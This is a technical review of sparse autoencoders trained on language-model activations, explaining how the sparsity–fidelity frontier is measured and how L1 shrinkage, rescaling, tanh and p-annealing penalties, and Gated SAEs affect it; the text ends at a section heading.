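# The sparsity–fidelity frontier of sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

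## What the sparsity–fidelity frontier is and how to read it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. A sum of fewer directions is easier to interpret, but it usually matches the original activation less well. The sparsity–fidelity frontier is a curve that shows the closest match one method has attained for each number of directions. Since 2023, some researchers have tried to improve this curve by getting closer matches with the same number of directions.

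Researchers want such a decomposition because many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a model represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") in a layer than the layer has dimensions. It does this by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example, in which a single number represents two on-or-off features. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. A positive value then means the first feature is active, and a negative value means the second is. The code fails only when both are active and cancel out. If each is independently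 active on 5% of inputs, this happens on 0.25% of inputs.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models; neurons can respond to several things for other reasons too. The case for SAEs does not depend on this hypothesis. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the model represents some things differently.

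### The autoencoder and its training

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ dimensions. The SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix turns $x$ into $M$ numbers called pre-activations, one for each hidden unit, or latent. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero. In the simplest SAEs, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A latent is active when its value is above zero.

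Each latent $i$ also has its own column $d_i$ in the decoder matrix, which is a direction in the space of the original activations. The reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents, plus a constant:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The full set of directions is the dictionary, and $M$ is its width. Researchers choose $M$, making it much larger than $n$, so it is not an estimate of how many features the model has. Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Shi and colleagues relay a caution from its release that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

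During training the language model stays as it is. Researchers run text through it, collect the activations at one place in the network, and adjust only the SAE's two matrices and two bias vectors, by gradient descent, so as to lower a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty on using many latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. The most direct penalty would be the number of active latents, but the derivative of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The SAEs of 2023 instead used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations. This penalty requires decoder columns of fixed length. Otherwise training could halve every activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing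 the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

Other designs have no penalty and build the limit into $\sigma$. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each input and zeroes the rest. Either way, the researcher controls sparsity with one parameter, $\lambda$ or $k$.

### How to measure sparsity and fidelity

L0 is the average number of active latents per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word:

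$$\text{L0} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

Lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The most direct measure of fidelity is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the mean squared reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

Take four tokens, with invented numbers:

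| Token | Active latents | Squared reconstruction error | Squared distance from the mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 0.6 | 5 |

L0 is 4 and FVU is 0.6 / 5 = 0.12. Some researchers instead report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU, or 88% here. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) calls FVU normalised MSE.

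FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ from how much the model relies on it. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE from Braun and others (2024) in which 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other inputs, at tokens after the first, barely changed the model's output.

Two further measures therefore look at the model's predictions. Researchers let the language model run, put the reconstruction in the place of the original activation, and record the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Write CE(original) for the loss of the untouched model, CE(SAE) for the loss with reconstructions, and CE(zero) for the loss when the activation is set to zero. Then

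$$\text{delta LM loss} = \text{CE(SAE)} - \text{CE(original)}$$

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE(SAE)} - \text{CE(original)}}{\text{CE(zero)} - \text{CE(original)}}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model's loss is 2.50 with the original activations, 2.65 with the SAE's reconstructions and 10.00 with the activations set to zero. Delta LM loss is 0.15, and the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token drops from about 8.2% to 7.1%. Loss recovered is 1 − 0.15 / 7.50, or 98%. That figure is flattering because zeroing an activation can do so much damage that even poor reconstructions score well by comparison.

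Lower values are better for FVU and delta LM loss, but higher values are better for loss recovered. A good frontier is therefore close to the lower left corner in plots of FVU or delta LM loss, and close to the upper left corner in plots of loss recovered. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used delta LM loss as its main measure and FVU as a second one.

### From training runs to a curve

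Each trained SAE gives one point, with an L0 and a fidelity. To get a curve, researchers fix the design and the width, train several SAEs at different values of $\lambda$ or $k$, and join the resulting points. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a small set of such points. The activations come from a toy network that represents 32 features in 8 dimensions. Each SAE has 128 latents, and each row averages three runs with different random seeds.

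| Method | Setting | L0 | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | λ = 0.003 | 14.68 | 0.00309 |
| L1 penalty | λ = 0.01 | 10.69 | 0.00334 |
| L1 penalty | λ = 0.03 | 7.90 | 0.00515 |
| TopK | k = 13 | 12.92 | 0.00031 |

The three L1 rows trace a short frontier. As $\lambda$ rises, L0 falls and the error grows. The TopK point lies far below this frontier. At an L0 of about 13, a line through the L1 points gives a loss near 0.0032, ten times the TopK loss, and this gap is much larger than the spread between seeds. But its size is a poor guide to the gap in language models. Eight independent directions already span an 8-dimensional space, so when an SAE has 13 active latents, the choice of latents matters little. Gao and colleagues note more generally that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions.

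The comparison above needed interpolation because no L1 run had the same L0 as the TopK run. This is normal. The relation between $\lambda$ and L0 is nonlinear and differs from model to model, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes, so a researcher cannot tell in advance which $\lambda$ will give an L0 of 50. Gao and colleagues interpolated between neighbouring points on logarithmic axes. *SynthSAEBench* describes a controller that tracks a running average of L0 during training and adjusts the penalty until L0 settles at the target.

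A published frontier also depends on how well the autoencoders were trained, so better tuning might improve it. In their Gated SAE experiments, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that some frontiers were not monotonic, with fidelity getting worse at points where more latents were active. They attributed this to difficulties in training.

### Two ways to state the same gain

When one curve lies wholly on the better side of another, researchers call it a Pareto improvement. There are two natural ways to say how large it is. One is to read across the plot at equal fidelity and report how many fewer latents the new method needs. The other is to read up or down at equal L0 and report how much better the reconstruction is. The resulting numbers can sound very different. Here are two invented frontiers, with FVU at each L0:

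| L0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.130 | 0.105 |
| New method | 0.160 | 0.130 | 0.105 | 0.085 |

The old method reaches an FVU of 0.130 with 100 active latents, and the new one reaches it with 50, so it is correct to say that the new method "halves the number of active latents at equal fidelity". At an L0 of 100, the new method lowers FVU from 0.130 to 0.105, so it is also correct to say that it "raises explained variance from 87% to 89.5%".

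The slope of the curve links the reduction in latents at equal fidelity to the reduction in error at equal L0. If FVU is proportional to $\text{L0}^{-a}$ near the point of interest, a method that needs $s$ times fewer latents at equal fidelity has an FVU $s^{a}$ times lower at equal L0. In the table $a$ is about 0.3, so a factor of 2 in latents corresponds to a factor of only about 1.23 in error. On a flatter frontier, the same reduction in error corresponds to a larger reduction in latents, so an improvement looks more impressive when reported in latents.

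Papers have used both kinds of comparison. For Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported half as many active latents at comparable fidelity. For JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own learned threshold, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported similar or better fidelity at a given sparsity than Gated and TopK SAEs. Ranking these two gains requires looking at the curves, including where along them each gain occurs. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a change to how SAEs are trained, shows improvements for ReLU SAEs at all four sparsity levels tested. For TopK and a close relative, BatchTopK, the improvement it describes is in the low-sparsity regime of one wide dictionary.

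### What has to stay the same

We can attribute a shift in the frontier to a method only if little else has changed. The language model matters, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error at 32 active latents. The layer also matters, because activations at different layers differ in variance and in how they affect the model's predictions. These differences change FVU and delta LM loss even for equally good SAEs.

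Width has an especially large effect. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the normalised MSE of a fully trained TopK SAE on GPT-4 activations from its width and $k$. With 32 active latents, the formula gives about 0.47 at a width of 32,768 and about 0.36 at a width of 1,048,576. The narrower SAE needs about 256 active latents to reach 0.36. These values come from a fitted curve, not direct measurements, but they show that a researcher who compared the wide SAE with the narrow one could report an eightfold cut in L0 without having improved the method.

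In the same experiments, the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6 or 0.65, so a dictionary twice as wide needs about one and a half times the data. A small token budget therefore puts wide dictionaries at a disadvantage, and it would do the same to any method that learns slowly but ends up ahead. Budgets vary widely. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained all the SAEs in their JumpReLU comparison on 8 billion tokens, at a width of 131,000 and on the same layers of Gemma 2 9B, and checked that the training curves had flattened. *Aligned Training* used 50 million tokens for its main comparison, then repeated the test at 500 million.

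Sometimes an equal width is itself unfair. A training step for a Gated SAE costs up to 50% more computation than one for the baseline, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the baseline 50% more latents. The gain they reported therefore survived a handicap in width. (Latents that have stopped activating complicate any such match, since they add to the nominal width and do no work.)

Even with all this under control, two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can differ. Barez and colleagues warn that few comparisons have rigorously checked whether the gap between two designs exceeds that variation. It is safest to treat a small gap between curves drawn from single runs as a tie.

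### An infinitely wide dictionary

Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly with only one active latent per input, so the frontier becomes perfect but worthless in that limit.

With enough latents, a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct every activation almost exactly while using only one latent at a time. If the decoder bias is the mean activation, the active latent has to supply only the difference between the activation and the mean. That difference has a direction and a length, so the encoder can activate the latent with the closest direction and use the length as its value. In two dimensions, 360 latents spaced one degree apart put every difference within half a degree of some latent's direction, which leaves a squared error of less than 0.0001 of the squared distance from the mean. In $n$ dimensions, the number of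 latents needed grows exponentially with $n$, so the construction is impractical for a real language model.

Such an SAE would have an L0 of 1, an FVU of 0 and a loss recovered of 100%, so no other SAE could beat it, but it would explain nothing. A French sentence about a dog and a French sentence about a tax return would activate two separate latents, with no shared latent for French. The dictionary would be a list of whole activations, whereas the purpose of decomposing activations is to find parts that recur across them. A researcher can therefore improve the frontier just by making the SAE wider and end up further from that aim. This is why Gao and colleagues treated the frontier as a means to an end and tested separately whether their latents matched known features and had simple explanations.

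## The L1 dictionaries of 2023 and the bias in their penalty

The autoencoders that later methods tried to beat come from two studies of autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They decomposed the residual stream, which is the vector that runs through the whole model and to which each layer adds its output. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used a transformer with a single layer. They decomposed the activations of its MLP, the block of neurons that processes each token separately. Both groups used a ReLU encoder and minimized squared error plus an L1 penalty, but the experiments differed a great deal in scale:

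| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the activation | 512 or 1,024 | 512 |
| Width of the dictionary | 0.5 to 8 times the dimensions | 1 to 256 times the dimensions (512 to 131,072) |
| Encoder matrix | Transpose of the decoder matrix | Separate from the decoder matrix |
| Training data | 5 to 50 million activations, 1 to 3 passes | 8 billion activations, no repeats |
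| Fidelity of one example | Perplexity rises from 25 to 40 | 79% of loss recovered |

The rise in perplexity from 25 to 40, measured at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, is a delta LM loss of ln(40/25), or 0.47, because perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. The 79% is for the 4,096-latent dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely. A dictionary 32 times as wide recovered 94.5%. They considered such percentages overestimates, and in informal experiments they reached similarly high ones by training a new transformer with a small MLP.

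Both groups plotted sparsity against fidelity. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient, they consistently got a smooth curve, with no bend where extra latents stopped helping. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts. It also means the curve doesn't single out an L0 at which to compare two methods. Bricken and colleagues plotted L0 against the language model's loss when reconstructions replaced its activations, but each line in their plot held the coefficient fixed and varied the width. To get a frontier in this report's sense, one has to fix the width and vary the coefficient.

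Bricken and colleagues had also looked for a single number to replace such plots. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but dropped this measure because it did not generally track interpretability or sparsity. Some runs with an L0 in the hundreds scored better than much sparser ones because their reconstruction error was low.

The main claim of both studies was that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, and the frontier was secondary. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each latent from text that activates it, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the latent's activations on other text. The predictions matched the real activations better for latents than for neurons or for directions found by older statistical methods, though the advantage nearly vanished in the last layer. Narrow dictionaries scored about as well as wide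 ones on this test but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Both groups chose the sparse autoencoder for reasons other than fidelity. Mathematicians had long ago developed stronger algorithms for sparse decomposition, which search for the best combination of directions for each input. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these but chose the autoencoder because it can handle billions of activations, and because a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

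### How the penalty shrinks activations

Some of the missing fidelity came from dictionaries that were too narrow or trained on too little data. The L1 penalty also reduces fidelity, even when the dictionary contains exactly the right direction.

Take one latent whose decoder column has length 1, and an input that equals that column. The perfect activation is $f = 1$. Training minimizes

$$(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

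The derivative is $-2(1 - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at

$$f = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the best activation is therefore 0.5, half the correct value. The autoencoder could reconstruct this input exactly, but the total loss would be higher.

If the input is $g$ times the column, the same calculation gives $f = g - \lambda/2$, or zero when $g$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount, so weak activations lose a larger share of their value. With $\lambda = 1$, an activation that should be 4 becomes 3.5, one that should be 1 becomes 0.5, and one that should be 0.4 becomes zero. The feature's frequency doesn't affect these values. The latent is zero on inputs without the feature and adds nothing to the loss there, so the frequency scales the whole loss without moving its minimum.

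Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, gave this derivation and called the effect feature suppression. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call it shrinkage in their Gated SAE paper, and this report uses that name. Statisticians know it from the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The penalty selects a few variables and also shrinks their coefficients.

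Shrinkage affects the whole L1 frontier. Suppose an input activates $k$ latents with perpendicular directions. Each activation is too small by $\lambda/2$, so shrinkage alone causes a squared error of $k\lambda^2/4$. Lowering L0 requires raising $\lambda$, and doubling $\lambda$ quadruples the shrinkage error per active latent. The sparser autoencoder therefore reconstructs less well partly because it uses fewer latents, which is the only loss due to sparsity itself, and partly because it underestimates the activations of those it still uses.

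Values of $\lambda$ can't be compared directly across studies that scale the reconstruction error differently. Cunningham and colleagues summed the error over the dimensions of the activation, while Bricken and colleagues averaged it. Averaging over $n$ dimensions makes the error term $n$ times smaller, which increases the amount subtracted to $\lambda n/2$. Wright and Sharkey also averaged, over 512 dimensions, so in the one-latent formula their $\lambda$ of 0.002 subtracts about 0.51 from every activation.

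### The scaling loophole

The derivation assumed a decoder column of length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking the encoder and enlarging the decoder to match.

Both founding studies closed the loophole by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1. This constraint needs some care during training. At first Bricken and colleagues simply reset every column to length 1 after each update. The reset cancels any part of an update that would lengthen or shorten a column. The optimizer, Adam, sets its next steps using averages of past gradients, and those averages still included the cancelled part. Removing that part of the gradient before each update gave a small but real reduction in total loss. (A later alternative leaves the columns free and multiplies each activation by the length of its column inside the penalty.)

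The constraint closes the loophole, but it also stops columns from growing to make up for activations that are too small, so the shrinkage remains.

### Why a ReLU must choose between two errors

The ReLU also contributes to the problem, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate in their JumpReLU paper with a toy picture of a single latent. The pre-activation is high when the latent's feature is present and low when the feature is absent. The low values are not always negative, because other features' directions partly overlap with this feature's direction.

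Suppose a latent represents French. Its pre-activations are between 2 and 4 on French text, which are the right magnitudes for the reconstruction, and between −1 and 0.5 on non-French text. A ReLU zeroes the negative values, but an English token with a pre-activation of 0.3 still activates the latent. Such false positives raise L0. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.5 removes them all, so the latent is active only on French text. But it also lowers the French activations to between 1.5 and 3.5, which makes each of them 0.5 too small.

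A ReLU's one adjustable number, the bias, determines both whether the latent is active and how large its activation is. The lower bias in this example has exactly the same effect as an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$, since both subtract 0.5 from every activation and zero any that were below 0.5. Shrinkage in an L1-trained autoencoder therefore also filters out false positives. Removing the penalty would restore the magnitudes but let the false positives back in.

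JumpReLU avoids the choice by giving each latent a separate threshold. It sets pre-activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. In early 2024, researchers were also trying to correct shrinkage while keeping the ReLU.

### Rescaling a trained autoencoder

Wright and Sharkey first measured the problem. They trained autoencoders of width 2,048 on the residual stream after each of Pythia-70M's six layers, and compared the length of each reconstruction with that of the original activation. The reconstructions were on average 11% to 16% too short in the first five layers, but only 0.5% too short in the last.

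These figures probably overstate shrinkage, since a reconstruction can be too short for other reasons. If the dictionary has no direction for some part of the activation, the reconstruction will lack that part. An otherwise perfect reconstruction that lacks a tenth of the activation's squared length is about 5% too short.

To repair this, they multiply each latent's activation by its own adjustable factor, placed between the encoder and the decoder. They then freeze the encoder, drop the sparsity penalty and train briefly on reconstruction error. Because the encoder is frozen, each latent is active on the same tokens as before, so this training lowers the error without changing L0.

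| What they trained | Cut in squared error | Share of the perplexity increase removed |
|---|---|---|
| The original autoencoder, unmodified (control) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scaling factors only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scaling factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scaling factors, decoder directions and decoder bias | 8.8% | 24.1% |

These figures are averages over the six layers. The control shows that extra training alone explains almost none of the gain. Wright and Sharkey also tried training parts of the encoder, which drastically reduced sparsity. This result is expected from the French example, because false positives come back when no penalty holds the biases down.

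The results for the version with trainable decoder directions varied by layer:

| Layer | L0 | Squared error before | Squared error after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 0.0159 | 0.0154 | 93.8 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 0.0270 | 0.0257 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 45.5 | 0.0431 | 0.0379 | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 38.5 | 0.0507 | 0.0454 | 85.1 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 49.8 | 0.0645 | 0.0582 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
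| 6 | 80.7 | 0.1167 | 0.1024 | 73.2 | 61.3 |

The language model's loss fell by 0.09 to 0.18 across layers. In layer 1, squared error fell by only 3%, but prediction had one of its largest improvements, so the two measures of fidelity can show gains of different sizes.

The method should reduce interpretability very little. With scaling factors alone, every latent keeps its direction and the tokens on which it is active, so any description of it still fits. When the decoder directions are trainable too, they rotate slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 between old and new directions (1 means no rotation). These arguments rest on how the method works, and Wright and Sharkey did not support them with ratings of latents before and after.

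Scaling can only partly undo shrinkage, because no single factor can reverse the penalty's subtraction for activations of different sizes. Suppose the correct activation of the earlier latent with $\lambda = 1$ is 1 on half of its tokens and 4 on the other half. Shrinkage reduces these to 0.5 and 3.5. The best single factor, 1.16, turns them into 0.58 and 4.06. This removes 64% of the squared error but leaves the weak activations far too small and the strong ones slightly too large. Scaling also can't restore activations that the penalty has pushed to zero.

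The measurements supported only part of the one-latent theory. As predicted, latents with weaker activations needed larger factors (the correlation between the factor and the logarithm of activation strength was −0.71). Under the theory, frequency should not matter, but latents that were active more often also needed larger factors. That correlation was 0.79, and it fell only to 0.65 after controlling for strength. The derivation leaves out the fact that real latents overlap and are active together. Wright and Sharkey had expected overlap to weaken rare latents most, by adding noise to the encoder, and had not expected their decoder-side repair to correct for it, so the effect of frequency remained unexplained.

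A 9% cut in squared error is modest. Because the encoder stays frozen, the cut reflects only what better magnitudes and slightly rotated directions can add after an L1 penalty has already chosen the active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used their Gated SAEs to test whether a method free of shrinkage from the start does better.

### Penalties that level off

One can also change the penalty so that it stops pushing on large activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from that February, describe an attempt with the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that rises from zero and levels off at 1. The authors had come to believe that shrinkage was partly responsible for the disappointing share of loss that their autoencoders recovered. They replaced the L1 cost of an activation $f$ with

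$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

Near $f = 0$ the slope of this curve is $A$, so a barely active latent is pushed towards zero as strongly as under an L1 penalty with coefficient $A$. At large $f$ the curve is flat, so there is almost no push. With $A = B = 1$, an activation that should be 4 settles at about 3.999, and one that should be 1 settles at about 0.67, where the L1 penalty gave 3.5 and 0.5. The penalty on a strongly active latent is nearly constant, at $A/B$, so the total penalty comes closer to a count of active latents.

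The autoencoders improved on the L1 frontier in L0 and loss recovered, "often by a wide margin", though the note gives no figures. But their latents were much harder to interpret. The note attributes this to too many latents that are active very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. The researchers varied $A$ and $B$ over a wide range and tried small changes to the architecture, but nothing fixed the problem, and they set the method aside. One idea was that an L1 penalty keeps latents rare because it keeps pushing strong activations down. If only the total push mattered, a strong enough tanh penalty should also have removed the frequent latents, and it did not.

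Anthropic softened this verdict in a later update, after testing Gated and TopK autoencoders. Like the tanh penalty, both methods reduce shrinkage, and both produced more high-frequency latents than the L1 baseline. When researchers rated 100 latents without knowing which autoencoder each came from, they found no discernible difference between methods. The high-frequency latents were a serious problem mainly at high L0. In a TopK run with 100 active latents per token, dozens of latents were active on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Anthropic concluded that the tanh results might have been less pathological than they seemed, at least for wide dictionaries at low L0.

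By January 2025, a tanh penalty was back in the recipe that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) recommends as a starting point for other groups. The recipe combines it with a JumpReLU and several other changes that Anthropic had not tested extensively individually, so this does not show that a tanh penalty works well with a plain ReLU.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, changed the shape of the penalty gradually during training. Their method, p-annealing, raises each activation to a power $p$ before adding it to the penalty:

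$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)^{p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the L1 penalty. As $p$ approaches zero, every positive activation costs nearly 1 and the sum approaches the number of active latents. Training starts at $p = 1$, stays there for a while, and then lowers $p$ steadily to 0.2. The cost of a single activation under each penalty, before multiplying by a coefficient, looks like this:

| Activation | L1 | tanh, with A = B = 1 | Power 0.2 |
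|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

Increasing an activation a hundredfold multiplies the L1 penalty by 100 but the penalty at $p = 0.2$ by only 2.5. The $p = 0.2$ penalty depends mostly on whether a latent is active at all, so training with it strongly favors switching off weak latents and does little to shrink strong ones.

Karvonen and colleagues start training with the L1 penalty, which is easier to optimize, and change the objective after reaching a good region. At $p = 0.2$ the penalty is far from convex, and gradient descent that starts there easily gets stuck in a poor solution, as they saw in early experiments.

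Lowering $p$ also changes the overall size of the penalty. With a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the result was worse than using one value of $p$ throughout. Karvonen and colleagues therefore store the latent activations from recent batches. Each time $p$ changes, they rescale $\lambda$ so that the total penalty on those batches stays the same:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}}\,\frac{\sum f^{\,p_{\text{old}}}}{\sum f^{\,p_{\text{new}}}}$$

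They tested the method on two small transformers, one trained on chess games and the other on Othello games. The models are given only lists of moves, but researchers had already found that the state of the board can be read from the models' activations. This provides a known set of features to look for, such as "there is a knight on f3", so the latents can be tested without relying on anyone's impression of them.

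One score, coverage, is the average F1 score of the latents that best detect each such property. F1 is 1 for a detector with no misses and no false alarms. The other score, board reconstruction, uses only latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal some property, and measures how much of the board they recover in 1,000 new games. Both scores depend on which properties the researchers thought to list, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge.

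They report that p-annealing beat the plain L1 autoencoder and roughly matched Gated SAEs on loss recovered at a given L0 and on the two board scores. P-annealing changes only the penalty, so it avoids the extra computation that a Gated SAE needs at each training step. The board scores also showed no sign of the damage to interpretability that Anthropic had reported for the tanh penalty. These results come from one layer in each of two models, each trained only on a board game, so it remains unclear whether p-annealing would match Gated SAEs on a model trained on ordinary text.

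## Gated autoencoders separate detection from magnitude

In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed the Gated SAE, whose encoder splits the ReLU's two jobs between two paths. One path detects which latents should be active, and the other estimates their magnitudes. The L1 penalty applies only to the detection path. They revised the paper for that year's NeurIPS conference under the title *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024).

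### Two paths with shared directions

The detection path, or gate, computes one number per latent:

$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

The magnitude path computes another:

$$m(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

If $\pi_i(x)$ is above zero, the gate is open and latent $i$ has activation $m_i(x)$. Otherwise its activation is zero, however large $m_i(x)$ is. The decoder is unchanged.

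Two separate encoder matrices would make the whole autoencoder about 50% larger. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by giving both paths the same directions. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ multiplied by one positive number:

$$(W_{\text{mag}})_{ij} = \exp(r_{\text{mag},i})\,(W_{\text{gate}})_{ij}$$

A Gated SAE therefore has only two more parameters per latent than an ordinary one, the rescaling number $r_{\text{mag},i}$ and a second bias. For activations with 1,000 dimensions, it has 2,003 parameters per latent instead of 2,001.

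### The gate is a threshold

With shared directions, the two paths reduce to a single encoder with an unusual activation function. Take one latent and ignore the decoder bias. Write $u$ for $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $\rho$ for $\exp(r_{\text{mag}})$. The gate is open when

$$u + b_{\text{gate}} > 0$$

The magnitude path's pre-activation is $z = \rho u + b_{\text{mag}}$. Since $\rho$ is positive, we can multiply the inequality by $\rho$ without reversing it, and then rearrange it to get a condition on $z$:

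$$z > \theta, \qquad \theta = b_{\text{mag}} - \exp(r_{\text{mag}})\,b_{\text{gate}}$$

The latent's activation is $z$ when $z$ is above both $\theta$ and zero, and zero otherwise. This is the JumpReLU function, and later JumpReLU SAEs train $\theta$ directly.

For the French latent from the previous section, setting $r_{\text{mag}}$ and $b_{\text{mag}}$ to zero and $b_{\text{gate}}$ to −0.5 gives a $\theta$ of 0.5. This removes the false positives on other text and leaves the activations on French text at their correct size.

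In practice the two groups of tokens overlap, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues also give a toy example of this. The latent's pre-activation averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A plain ReLU with no bias would be active on half of the inputs without the feature. Lowering its bias by 1 reduces this to 16%, but also subtracts 1 from every activation. Doubling the results brings the average back to 2, but turns 1.5 into 1 and 3 into 4. An activation function that jumps at 1 is active on the same inputs and leaves 1.5 and 3 unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer this example as an aid to intuition and note that they had not tested it empirically.

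The jump causes problems for some later uses of the autoencoder. Integrated gradients, for example, measures how much each latent contributes to an output by adding up gradients at a few points along a path. A jump between two of those points can make the sum inaccurate.

### Three terms in the loss

An obvious way to train the gate would be to penalize the number of open gates. But gradient descent can't minimize that count, for the same reason that it can't minimize L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this loss instead:

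$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}(f(x))\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi_i(x)) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi(x)))\rVert_2^2$$

The reconstruction term, on the left, is the squared error of the autoencoder's actual output. It trains the decoder and the magnitude path. No penalty applies to the activations $f(x)$, so this term does not favor values that are too small.

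The sparsity term (the middle one) is an L1 penalty on the positive values of $\pi$. These values have useful gradients, unlike the gate's binary output. Training on this term alone would close every gate.

The auxiliary term, on the right, prevents this. It measures the decoder's error when it reconstructs the input using the positive values of $\pi$ as activations. If a latent helps with this reconstruction, closing its gate increases the error.

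Together, the sparsity and auxiliary terms are the old L1 loss applied to the gate, so the gate's values shrink just as ordinary activations do. With $\lambda = 1$, an input equal to 4 times a latent's column gives a gate value of 3.5. The magnitude path can still produce 4, because only the sign of the gate value affects the output. But if the input is 0.4 times the column, the penalty closes the gate, and the magnitude path can't reopen it.

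The auxiliary reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which always has the decoder's current values but passes no gradients back to it. If the auxiliary term could update the decoder, training would fit the dictionary partly to the shrunken gate values, and the bias from the L1 penalty would spread to the directions that the main reconstruction uses.

The separation is still incomplete because the paths share encoder directions, which all three loss terms influence, including the L1 penalty. Only the decoder directions and the magnitude path's own scale and bias receive no direct gradient from the penalty.

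The auxiliary term requires running the decoder a second time, which adds 50% to the computation per training step. Total training time usually increases much less, because running the language model or reading saved activations from disk often takes longer than updating the autoencoder.

### Half as many latents at many sites

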